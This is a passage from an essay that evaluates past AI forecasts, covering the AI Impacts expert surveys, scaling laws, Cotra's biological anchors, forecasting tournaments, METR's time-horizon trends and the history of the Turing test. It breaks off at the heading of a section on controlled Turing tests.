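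The panel had given years for only three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%), so Levermore rounded each forecast down to the nearest of these, or up to 10% if it was lower. For example, the median respondent gave AI a 10% chance of writing good Python code for simple algorithms within 3 years and a 50% chance within 10. Levermore counted this as a 10% forecast. He judged that AI had achieved the task, so the squared gap was $(0.1 - 1)^2 = 0.81$.

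| Forecast after rounding | Tasks | Achieved by February 2023 | Total of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

The squared gaps add up to 6.80, and dividing by 32 gives the Brier score of 0.21 that Levermore reports. This is better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. But it is almost no better than the 0.216 that a forecaster would have scored by expecting nine successes, having no idea which tasks they would be, and saying 28% for every task.

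Levermore's rounding makes the panel look worse than it was. Six of the 24 tasks in the first row (25%) happened, compared with a rounded forecast of 10%, but many of the original forecasts were between 10% and 50%. The panel did seem to have some idea which tasks would come first. When Levermore reassigned the forecasts to tasks at random, the score worsened to 0.31. He tried only one random arrangement, but the average over all possible arrangements is about 0.27, which is still clearly worse than the panel's 0.21.

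He then tested whether the panel had been too optimistic or too pessimistic overall by shifting all of its dates.

| Waiting times in the forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times as long | 0.26 or 0.27 (he gives both) |
| 1.2 times as long | 0.25 |
| As the panel gave them | 0.21 |
| Divided by 1.2 | 0.24 |
| Divided by 1.5 | 0.29 |

The panel's own dates did best, and Levermore concluded that people should trust its remaining forecasts slightly more. But the evidence is weaker than it appears in the table. Applying his rounding rule to the forecasts he lists gives about 0.24 when the waits are multiplied by 1.5 and 0.25 when they are divided by 1.5, so the penalties may be smaller than he reports. With only 32 tasks, luck alone could shift such a comparison by up to 0.035, so the panel's forecasts might have been somewhat too early or too late overall without this test detecting it.

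Levermore also acknowledged that many of his verdicts were subjective, and gave a 90% range of 7 to 15 for the number of achieved tasks. He could count only what laboratories had made public, although the survey question was about what they could do if they chose to. This matters most for tasks that no large laboratory had much reason to attempt. If nobody has spent a year and a large budget on beating the best human players at Angry Birds, the lack of success is only weak evidence that it isn't feasible.

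### The 2022 panel and tasks already achieved

Alexander graded the same list a few months later, with two other judges, and was at first even more impressed. He counted six tasks that came before the panel's 50% date and six that were late, with only one, Angry Birds, missing the 90% date. He was especially struck by the forecast that AI would write a good high-school history essay in 2023, which he considered exactly right.

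That success depends on how the survey question was worded. The 2023 date comes from respondents who named a year. When the researchers combined their answers with the other group's, the 50% date was 9.6 years away, and the 2016 paper gives 2026. The grading is also open to dispute. Levermore had marked the essay task as not achieved in February 2023, partly because the survey's description required the essay to pass plagiarism detectors as well as receive high grades.

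Alexander changed his mind about the forecasters after seeing the 2022 survey. AI Impacts had deliberately repeated all 32 tasks, including those that AI had already done. In 2019 the program Pluribus had beaten professional poker players, including a World Series of Poker champion, and Alexander's judges all agreed that this met the poker milestone, but the 2022 panel expected it in 2027. By 2021 AI had also sorted images of unfamiliar objects into groups and written simple Python algorithms, but the panel expected both in 2025.

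Respondents may have assumed that a survey about the future would not include tasks AI had already achieved. To allow for this, Alexander looked at five tasks that he thought ChatGPT achieved when it came out, three months after the survey closed. The panel had expected them to take between four and ten years. In total, nine tasks came sooner than the 2022 panel's 50% dates, and none came on time or later. The panel had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so early.

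He explained the contrast between the two panels by arguing that respondents think in terms of years from now, not dates. Whenever they are asked about a task that sounds hard but not impossible, they say "about six years" to express a suitable amount of confidence in the field. That answer meant 2022 when given in 2016, which happened to be about right for many language tasks, but it meant 2028 when given in 2022, which was much too late.

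If respondents had simply placed the tasks the same number of years away in each survey, the predicted dates would have moved six years later between 2016 and 2022. The median date moved by half that, or three years.

Other evidence suggests that researchers do respond to events. Between 2022 and 2023, the predicted dates for the 32 tasks moved one year earlier on average, whereas they would have moved one year later if respondents had kept giving the same number of years from the present. Respondents may default to a standard number of years when nothing has caught their attention, and revise it when something as conspicuous as ChatGPT appears.

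The 2022 panel may also have done poorly partly because its members read the questions strictly. One task was to answer simple factual questions better than an expert with internet access. Alexander's judges credited ChatGPT with achieving this in 2022, but it often confidently made false statements, and a researcher who took the question to require a more reliable system could reasonably have named a later year. Strict reading is a less convincing explanation for the Python task, which required only short, readable code for algorithms such as sorting a list.

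The 2022 panel was also bad at predicting the order in which AI would achieve the tasks. The correlation between the expected and actual orders was only 0.1 to 0.2. Angry Birds was again the task the panel expected AI to achieve first.

### Where the milestones stand in 2026

The table lists the most disputed or surprising tasks, with the 50% dates from respondents who named a year. Combining the answers to both wordings in the 2016 survey gives 2050 instead of 2051 for the Putnam competition and about 2060 instead of 2066 for theorems. The verdicts date from 2023, and some may well have changed since.

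| Task | 2016 panel | 2022 panel | Latest dated verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 | 2027 | Achieved, on DeepSeek's figures of November 2025 |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | 2037 | Contested, after OpenAI's release of October 2026 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | Contested in 2023: Levermore no, Alexander yes |
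| Compose a US top-forty song | 2026 | 2029 | Not achieved, February 2023 |
| Produce a song that passes for Taylor Swift's | 2026 | 2027 | Not achieved, February 2023 |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km with a two-legged robot | 2026 | 2032 | Not achieved, February 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2021 | 2027 | Not achieved, February 2023 |
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not achieved, February 2023 |

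The Putnam is an annual contest for North American undergraduates, so hard that the median score is often close to zero. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, compared with 90 for the best human entrant. DeepSeek did not test the model under contest conditions, and the problems had been public for almost a year, but the score is far above the level the survey's milestone required. The 2016 panel had given this milestone only a 10% chance by 2031, and it was met about 25 years before the panel's 50% date. The 2022 panel's 50% date was much closer, at 2027.

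The theorem milestone is harder to judge. It requires AI to prove publishable theorems "routinely and autonomously", and to come up with those theorems itself. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a collection of mathematics manuscripts, which *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites in discussing mathematicians' fears about AI. The Next Web counted 722 papers, all written by an unreleased OpenAI model. Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, but OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors.

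The word "routinely" is easy to defend for a collection of that size. It is not yet known whether top journals would publish many of the papers, because referees have not had time to read them. Proving a conjecture that people had already stated also would not show that the model can choose worthwhile theorems for itself. If mathematicians accept that it can, both versions of the 2016 panel's forecast were over thirty years too late. The 2023 panel still put the milestone 22 years away.

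Levermore judged in 2023 that AI had advanced faster than forecast in writing text and code, but more slowly in games and robotics, where the panel had expected quick success. The laundry milestone had already passed its 50% date by then, while the running race had a 50% date of 2026, or 2028 with both wordings combined. The verdict on games is weaker, because laboratories that had tested their methods on games later put most of their effort into language models.

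The 2016 panel's forecasts for all 32 tasks imply that about 18 should have been feasible by the middle of 2026. This estimate uses the median year given for each probability and assumes that the probability rises evenly between those years. Levermore's ten tasks, the history essay and the Putnam make twelve. The forecast total would be about right if six of the other twenty tasks have become feasible since early 2023. That is plausible, because those twenty include translating as well as a bilingual amateur, reading text aloud like a voice actor and imitating a pop star.

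The panel was probably not far wrong about the overall amount of progress, but it made large errors in opposite directions on individual tasks. Its forecasts were a few years too late for much of the writing and coding, decades too late for mathematics, and too early for laundry and several games. The respondents seem to have judged difficulty partly by what people find hard. They expected to wait longest for theorems, the Putnam and a bestselling novel, and gave some of their earliest dates to Angry Birds and folding clothes. Researchers in the 1960s made a similar mistake about chess.

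## 2018–2026: forecasts from scaling laws, computing power and benchmark trends

Large language models, neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text, could do many writing and coding tasks earlier than the AI Impacts panels had expected. Forecasters had a published curve showing how much these networks would improve as they were made larger, which nobody had before AlexNet. This made the rise of language models easier to anticipate than AlexNet, and a few researchers did anticipate it. But forecasters could use the curve to predict only how well a model would guess the next word, and hardly anyone worked out from it what the model would be able to do.

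### What a scaling law predicts

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its error, or loss, is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it assigned to the token that did come next. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts this loss from the model's size, data and computing power.

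In December 2017 a team at the Chinese company Baidu reported that errors in translation, speech recognition and other tasks fell along a regular curve as training data grew. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. If a model with $N$ parameters had enough data, its loss was approximately

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8 \times 10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

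OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) had 1.5 billion parameters, so the formula gives it a loss of 2.30. Since $e^{-2.30} \approx 0.10$, such a model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 10%. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, the loss is 1.60 and the typical probability is about 20%. Each tenfold increase in size cuts the loss by 16%, so steady progress requires models to keep multiplying in size.

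Kaplan's team had tested models only up to about the size of GPT-2. When GPT-3 came out four months later, OpenAI reported that a similar curve for computing power continued, with small deviations, over a further hundredfold increase.

In 2022 a team at DeepMind found that the best way to train a model differed from the one in the 2020 paper. Companies were making their models too large and training them on too little text. DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters, less than half as many as GPT-3, but it was trained on more than four times as much text and did better on most tests. A forecaster who relied on the 2020 paper would have correctly predicted that models would improve, but not the most efficient way to improve them.

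### Who expected scaling to work

Before GPT-3 appeared, Kaplan and colleagues published a forecast, based on a formula, that larger language models would perform better than existing ones.

In March 2019, a month after OpenAI announced GPT-2, the AI researcher Rich Sutton argued in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* that methods able to use more computing power had always eventually beaten methods built on human knowledge. He did not single out language models or give a date. Gwern, who had missed the revival of neural networks, argued after GPT-3's release that making such models larger might be enough to reach human-level AI.

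Yann LeCun disagreed. In October 2020 he compared scaling up language models to building high-altitude aeroplanes in the hope of reaching the Moon. He made a more testable claim in January 2022, when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a machine trained only on text, even one as powerful as a "GPT-5000", would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object lying on it. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly by 2023. Gary Marcus wrote in March 2022 that deep learning might already be running into the limits of scaling. A year later GPT-4 did far better than its predecessors on most academic exams. Both men mainly argued that language models would not reach human-level AI, which GPT-4 did not disprove, but they underestimated how much more scaling would achieve.

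Supporters of scaling also missed some developments. GPT-3's most surprising ability was learning a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without further training. GPT-2 had shown faint signs of this ability, but the scaling formula did not indicate when it would become useful.

ChatGPT should have been less of a surprise, at least to specialists. OpenAI described the main training method in January 2022 and sold access to similar models for months before launching ChatGPT that November. Yet the AI Impacts panel, surveyed that summer, had expected it to be years before AI could do the tasks that Alexander credits to ChatGPT. Almost everyone also underestimated how many people would use such a model once it was on a free website. OpenAI seems to have done so itself, since it launched ChatGPT as a modest "research preview".

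### Why predictable error did not mean predictable abilities

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's performance before it finished training the model. It fitted a curve to models that had used no more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and the curve predicted the final loss accurately. It also used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power to predict how often GPT-4 would solve simple Python problems. OpenAI excluded the 15 hardest of the 164 problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. Outsiders could not check the forecasts in advance, because OpenAI published them with the results in March 2023.

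Other abilities were harder to predict. OpenAI's second-largest version of GPT-3, with 13 billion parameters, solved fewer than 10% of three-digit additions, while the full model solved 80%. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of similar cases. They called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it.

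Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has ten steps and earns credit only if all of them are right. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, its chance of a correct answer is $p^{10}$.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
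|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The figures in the left-hand column could rise smoothly as models grow, while those in the right-hand column stay near zero and then rise sharply. Schaeffer's team found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for nearly correct answers.

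This explains many of the jumps, but they still matter, because a person who needs a correct sum can't use one with only most of its digits right. A forecaster also has to know in advance which smooth measure to follow and how high it must rise before the task becomes feasible.

Later work has made some progress on this. In 2024 David Owen of the research group Epoch AI predicted AI models' scores from those of models trained with a tenth of the computing power. His average error was 6 percentage points for the combined score on a group of difficult tasks and 18 points for individual tasks. The same year Charlie Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on a task to see how close they were to mastering it. In some cases this showed whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. That is useful warning for a company planning its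 next model, but it covers only months of progress, which is too short for a forecast of human-level AI.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to fill the gap in Moravec's calculation by estimating the computing power needed to train an intelligent program. She was forecasting "transformative AI", which she defined as software that affects the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did (quoted in Hadshar, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*).

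Cotra first estimated how much computing a training run would take with the methods of 2020. She put the human brain at about $10^{15}$ operations a second and assumed that a comparable program would need about ten times as many. The total then depends on how many lessons the program needs and how long each one lasts. Suppose it needs $10^{15}$ lessons. If each takes one second, training requires

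$$10^{16} \times 1 \times 10^{15} = 10^{31} \text{ operations}$$

If each lesson takes about three hours because the program must finish a long task before finding out whether it succeeded, the total is $10^{35}$ operations. Cotra also considered how much computing a brain does while growing up, about $10^{24}$ operations, and how much all animal brains did over evolution, about $10^{41}$. She weighted these "biological anchors" by how plausible she found them, which gave a very wide distribution centred on roughly $10^{35}$.

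She then estimated when somebody could afford it. In her central case a dollar bought $10^{17}$ operations in 2020, and this doubled every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run reached $1 billion in 2025 and doubled every two years until it hit 1% of US economic output. Better methods halved the computing required every two to three years. With a three-year halving time, the calculation for 2050 is roughly

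$$\underbrace{5 \times 10^{11}}_{\text{dollars}} \times \underbrace{4 \times 10^{20}}_{\text{operations per dollar}} \times \underbrace{10^{3}}_{\text{better methods}} = 2 \times 10^{35}$$

That is close to the centre of Cotra's distribution, so the chance of having enough computing power by then should be about even. Hadshar reports that the full model gave probabilities of 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. Cotra thought the model would overstate the near-term chances, because data and testing also take time, and understate the long-term ones, because researchers might find a completely different route.

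In 2022 she moved her own median to 2040, though no biological estimate had changed. She moved it because she had come to think that the program only needed to be able to automate AI research, and that it could learn largely from programming, where training tasks are short.

Yudkowsky's main objection was that the brain's computing power is a very poor guide to how much a machine will need. He argued that brains and computers use their resources so differently that the amount depends almost entirely on the method, and nobody knew what the method would be. Cotra's wide distribution allows for some of this uncertainty, but its centre is still based on estimates of the brain's computing power.

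Cotra's estimates of money and hardware have held up well so far. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, one of the largest models of 2025, cost about $490 million to train and took $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations. Her assumptions for that year imply $4 \times 10^{26}$ operations. But she greatly underestimated how quickly methods would improve. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power language models needed to reach a given loss had been halving about every eight months. If that continued from 2020 to 2026, methods became about 500 times as efficient, compared with about five times in her model.

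That hundredfold difference equals about five years of growth, because her three factors together multiply effective computing power by only about 2.5 each year. But the faster figure is based on text prediction, and methods may improve more slowly for the long tasks that dominate her estimate. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasts based on computing power now centre on the 2030s.

The model's output also depends heavily on who supplies the inputs. When the Forecasting Research Institute replaced some of Cotra's inputs with forecasts from superforecasters, the chance of sufficient computing power by 2050 fell from 46% to about 20%, and the median date moved to around 2080. The superforecasters also seemed to doubt the result. Their inputs implied about a 35% chance by 2070, but when asked directly, they gave transformative AI only a 3.8% chance. Part of the gap comes from the direct question's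 stricter definition, which required the world economy to grow by more than 15% in a year.

### The contests of 2021 and 2022

Nobody can check Cotra's date yet, but several contests have collected forecasts of test scores due within a few years. In August 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid the company Hypermind to gather predictions from experienced forecasters. Two of the questions were about language models' scores on MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

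| Test | Best score when forecast | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 44% | 57.1% | 67.5% |

The forecasters had expected AI to reach 52% on MATH in 2025, three years later than it did. Google's Minerva model set the record just as the contest's first year ended, so a slightly earlier deadline would have made the forecast look much better. On two questions about images and video, the forecasts were within four points of the outcome, one too high and one too low.

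In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting and trying to persuade one another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* grades the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions whose outcomes were known. Four of the 38 were about AI, including one on when it would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

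| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Participants could revise their forecasts until the end of October 2022, four months after Minerva's result, so they had seen MATH scores far exceed an earlier group's forecast. Most still predicted too little progress.

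The domain experts did better than the superforecasters on all four questions, but not by enough to call them good forecasters of AI. On Olympiad gold, their squared error was 0.84 and the superforecasters' was 0.95, while a forecast of 50% would have given an error of 0.25. There were also few AI specialists. By Hadshar's figures, only five to nine answered the tournament's questions about general AI.

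Experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate across all subjects, and the experts' lead on AI may partly reflect a general optimism about technology. Climate experts expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the price was $7.50. The climate experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, about twice the superforecasters' estimate and sixty times the actual amount. In both fields the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI, where progress was fast, but less accurate on these climate technologies, where it was slow.

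People could see Olympiad gold coming once it was closer. After a DeepMind system reached silver-medal standard in July 2024, a user of the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* posted a link to the news with the words "It's over". An AI system reached gold-medal standard a year later.

AI also seems harder to forecast than most subjects on Metaculus, a public forecasting website. Alexander cites the forecaster Vasco Grilo, who compared Metaculus's forecasts with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula that uses only how often something has happened before. Metaculus beat the formula by 1.25 points over 1,373 questions of all kinds, but by only 0.88 points on the 56 about AI. The AI questions may simply have been more difficult.

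### One-year forecasts and the expert panel

Forecasters who followed AI closely did much better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on 421 people, mostly recruited through a newsletter and social media, who made forecasts for the end of 2025. Cotra came third among them. Half of the group expected HLMI, in AI Impacts' strict sense, by 2030, so they were not typical researchers.

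| Measure | Score when forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
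| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were accurate, partly because some participants answered after OpenAI announced o3, which had already scored 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-bench. The forecasters did less well on other questions. They underestimated revenue by almost half and greatly overestimated public concern. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and similar weapons to "high", which it did. Forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 were no more accurate than the others, so accuracy on these short-range questions did not support either earlier or later dates for HLMI.

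In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a larger project, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Every month it surveys superforecasters, members of the public and 339 experts, who include computer scientists, economists and staff of AI companies. Events overtook several of its forecasts very quickly.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | Outcome so far |
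|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 | 14% | – | – | At least 33% |
| Length of software task AI can do with 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Year AI beats superforecasters on ForecastBench | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 | Probably level by July 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath in 2030 | 75% | – | 50% | 40.7% at the end of 2025 |

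The programming forecast proved too low within weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, a score the median expert had not expected until the end of 2030. But a reader pointed out that the test contained only 15 problems at this level. The expert forecast of 14% meant about two correct answers, and GPT-5.2 got five. Earlier models had already solved three of the problems between them.

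The second row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). When the survey opened on 20 April, the best model could do 1.5-hour tasks. Panelists expected that length to double by December, but it doubled before the survey closed.

It is less clear that AI is ahead of schedule on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting ability. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) disputes that the superforecasters' 2028 date makes them "bullish" about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* says the results fit a tie between AI and superforecasters better than a win for AI.

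Superforecasters were more cautious than experts in 2022, and Murphy and colleagues found that superforecasters still expected slightly less progress overall. But they gave earlier dates than the experts for ForecastBench and for eight-hour software tasks. They expected AI to complete those software tasks in 2028, while the experts expected 2030. The superforecasters may have learned from their earlier errors, or these questions may have suited people used to extending trends.

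The expert panel's widely quoted "23% chance" of rapid AI progress by 2030 came from a question about how panelists would judge the situation in that year. A panelist could expect 23 out of 100 colleagues to choose "rapid" without giving rapid progress a 23% chance. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that the institute corrected its wording after readers complained.

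### METR's time horizons

Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before models approach full marks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, looked for a measure that could keep rising. It timed skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the 50% time horizon. A one-hour horizon means that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however quickly the model works.

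In March 2025 METR reported that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The pace has since increased.

| Period | Doubling time | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average, as of August 2025 | About 210 days | Greenblatt |
| 2024 | About 185 days | Greenblatt |
| January to August 2025 | About 135 days | Greenblatt |
| METR's update of November 2026 | About 110 days | Faisal |

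The first three figures are from Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). The last is from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a working week.

Forecasts are sensitive to the doubling time. Going from a 40-hour task to a 2,000-hour one, about a year's work, takes 5.6 doublings, or 20 months at the latest rate and more than three years at the long-run average.

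Many of METR's tasks have also become too easy for the models. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that are too hard for it, and the original collection had few that took people more than a day. In May 2026 METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. Longer tasks are expensive to create because they require paying skilled people to spend days or weeks on each one, so METR now has to estimate how long some of them would take. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the November update, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

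The update also included work that a computer cannot easily mark. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. Companies can train models intensively on coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers, so gains in those subjects may be weak evidence of progress on work that needs judgement.

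Figures from inside OpenAI show the same gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents completed real research tasks without help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents still failed more than half the time on tasks of a few hours, although METR's chart suggests that the best models can handle a week's work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes that METR's trend greatly overstates what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is widening at an 80% success rate. He is right about the overstatement, but the evidence on the speed of progress is less clear. By October the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. The length of task they could handle had therefore more than doubled in seven months, which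 is at least as fast as METR's long-run trend.

### Do abilities arrive in jumps?

The steep slope of METR's curve suggests that models could go quickly from failing most tasks of a given length to completing most of them. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT (2026) tested this on ordinary office work. They gave 41 language models more than 6,000 tasks from a US government database of occupations. People with experience of the work then rated the answers over 60,000 times. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without changes.

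Success fell only slightly as tasks got longer. Mertens and colleagues at MIT found that the log-odds of success, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, dropped by 0.27 for every tenfold increase in task length, compared with 1.08 in METR's original data. If a model succeeds on half of one-hour tasks, the MIT slope implies 43% success on ten-hour tasks, while METR's implies 25%. Newer models improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks, so Mertens and colleagues describe progress as a rising tide. Success on 1.5-hour tasks rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

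The same data give a doubling time of 2.7 months for task length, even shorter than METR's, although success rates rose by only ten percentage points in 15 months. Both figures can be right because the slope is so flat, meaning that success rates fall only slowly as tasks get longer. Moving from 60% to 70% adds 0.44 to the log-odds, while doubling the length of a task lowers them by only $0.27 \times \log_{10} 2 \approx 0.08$, so the improvement is worth more than five doublings. With METR's steeper slope, it would be worth about 1.4 doublings, or one every 11 months. Because doubling times depend so much on the slope, Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates, and anyone who forecasts from doubling times should check how steep the underlying curve is.

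The researchers tested several explanations for the difference from METR. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks barely changed its slope, and errors in the recorded task lengths would have to be implausibly large to explain the difference. They think the type of task probably matters more, because METR's tasks usually have one right answer, while there are many acceptable ways to write a report or a lesson plan. The MIT tasks were also easier to attempt in some respects, since each came with all the necessary information, needed no files or other software, and asked for no more than 700 words.

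An average can rise smoothly even if performance on particular tasks jumps. If a thousand tasks each went from impossible to easy overnight, but on different dates, the average would still rise steadily. The study is good evidence against the idea that AI will suddenly master all office tasks of a certain length. But a bookkeeper or a translator might still see a sudden change in one part of the job, which is closer to what Wei's team meant by emergence.

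Mertens and colleagues project that models will produce acceptable answers to 88–97% of these text-based tasks by 2030. They consider this a fast scenario because it assumes computing power and methods keep improving at the recent rate.

### Which way the forecasts miss

Forecasts of test scores have usually been too low, and the error has been largest in mathematics. Hypermind's forecasters in 2021, superforecasters and experts in 2022, and the expert panel in 2025 all made this error. Extending the existing trend would often have been more accurate. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that did this, and even the median forecast, which was much more accurate than most individual forecasts, did not clearly beat it. That result covers all the tournament's subjects, many of which change slowly. But Epoch AI found that some people who underestimated scores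 on Cybench had relied on how hard the test looked instead of extending its past scores.

Trends can also lead forecasters to expect too much. Greenblatt had thought there was a reasonable case for 50% time horizons of eight hours by August 2025, because companies were spending so much more on training models to solve checkable problems. Progress that year was only about 50% faster than the historical rate, with no large jump. The forecasters who expected 88% on SWE-bench made a similar mistake, since several assumed scores would keep rising quickly until they reached the test's ceiling.

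Few people expected the acceleration that followed. Between August and October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the increase to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times.

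The estimate is uncertain, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful before publishing it. The estimate also relies on tests with easily checked answers, and METR noted that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. If the acceleration is real, a forecaster who extended the 2024 trend would again have underestimated test scores.

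## 2014–2026: machines judged human in conversation

Recent forecasts of test scores were mostly too low, but the field's oldest forecast was too optimistic. In 1950, Turing expected that by about 2000 machines would often pass for people in short written conversations. They first did so in controlled tests between 2023 and 2025. The length of the delay depends on how one reads one sentence of his paper.

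### Turing's 70% as a pass mark

In Turing's forecast, an interrogator who questions two players for five minutes correctly picks the human 70% of the time and picks the machine the other 30%. Many people have therefore treated 30% as the pass mark for the Turing test.

Turing probably didn't mean the 70% figure as a pass mark for his test. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) points out that it belongs to a separate prediction about the year 2000. Turing based the test on a parlour game in which a man pretends to be a woman, and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. Most researchers now ask whether judges do better than chance, which puts the pass mark at 50%. A machine that judges pick as the human 35% of the time would fulfil Turing's forecast, even though they could usually tell it from a person.

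### Eugene Goostman

From 1990 to 2020 the annual Loebner Prize reserved its grand prize for a program that could robustly fool expert judges. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) notes that nobody ever won it. But in June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot named Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test at an event in London. Ten of the 30 judges (33%) had taken it for a person after five-minute chats.

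Goostman's programmers had presented it as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy writing in his second language, which gave judges a reason to forgive bad grammar, ignorance and sudden changes of subject. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked it how many legs a camel has, it guessed three. The program had already fooled 29% of judges at a 2012 contest, so it crossed the 30% threshold without any obvious new ability.

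A score of 33% is not much better than that of a far simpler program. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, follows handwritten rules and often just turns the user's statements into questions. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) found that judges picked ELIZA as the human in 23% of games. If each of the 30 judges in London had a 23% chance of being fooled, there would have been about a one in eight chance of ten or more being fooled.

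### The controlled tests

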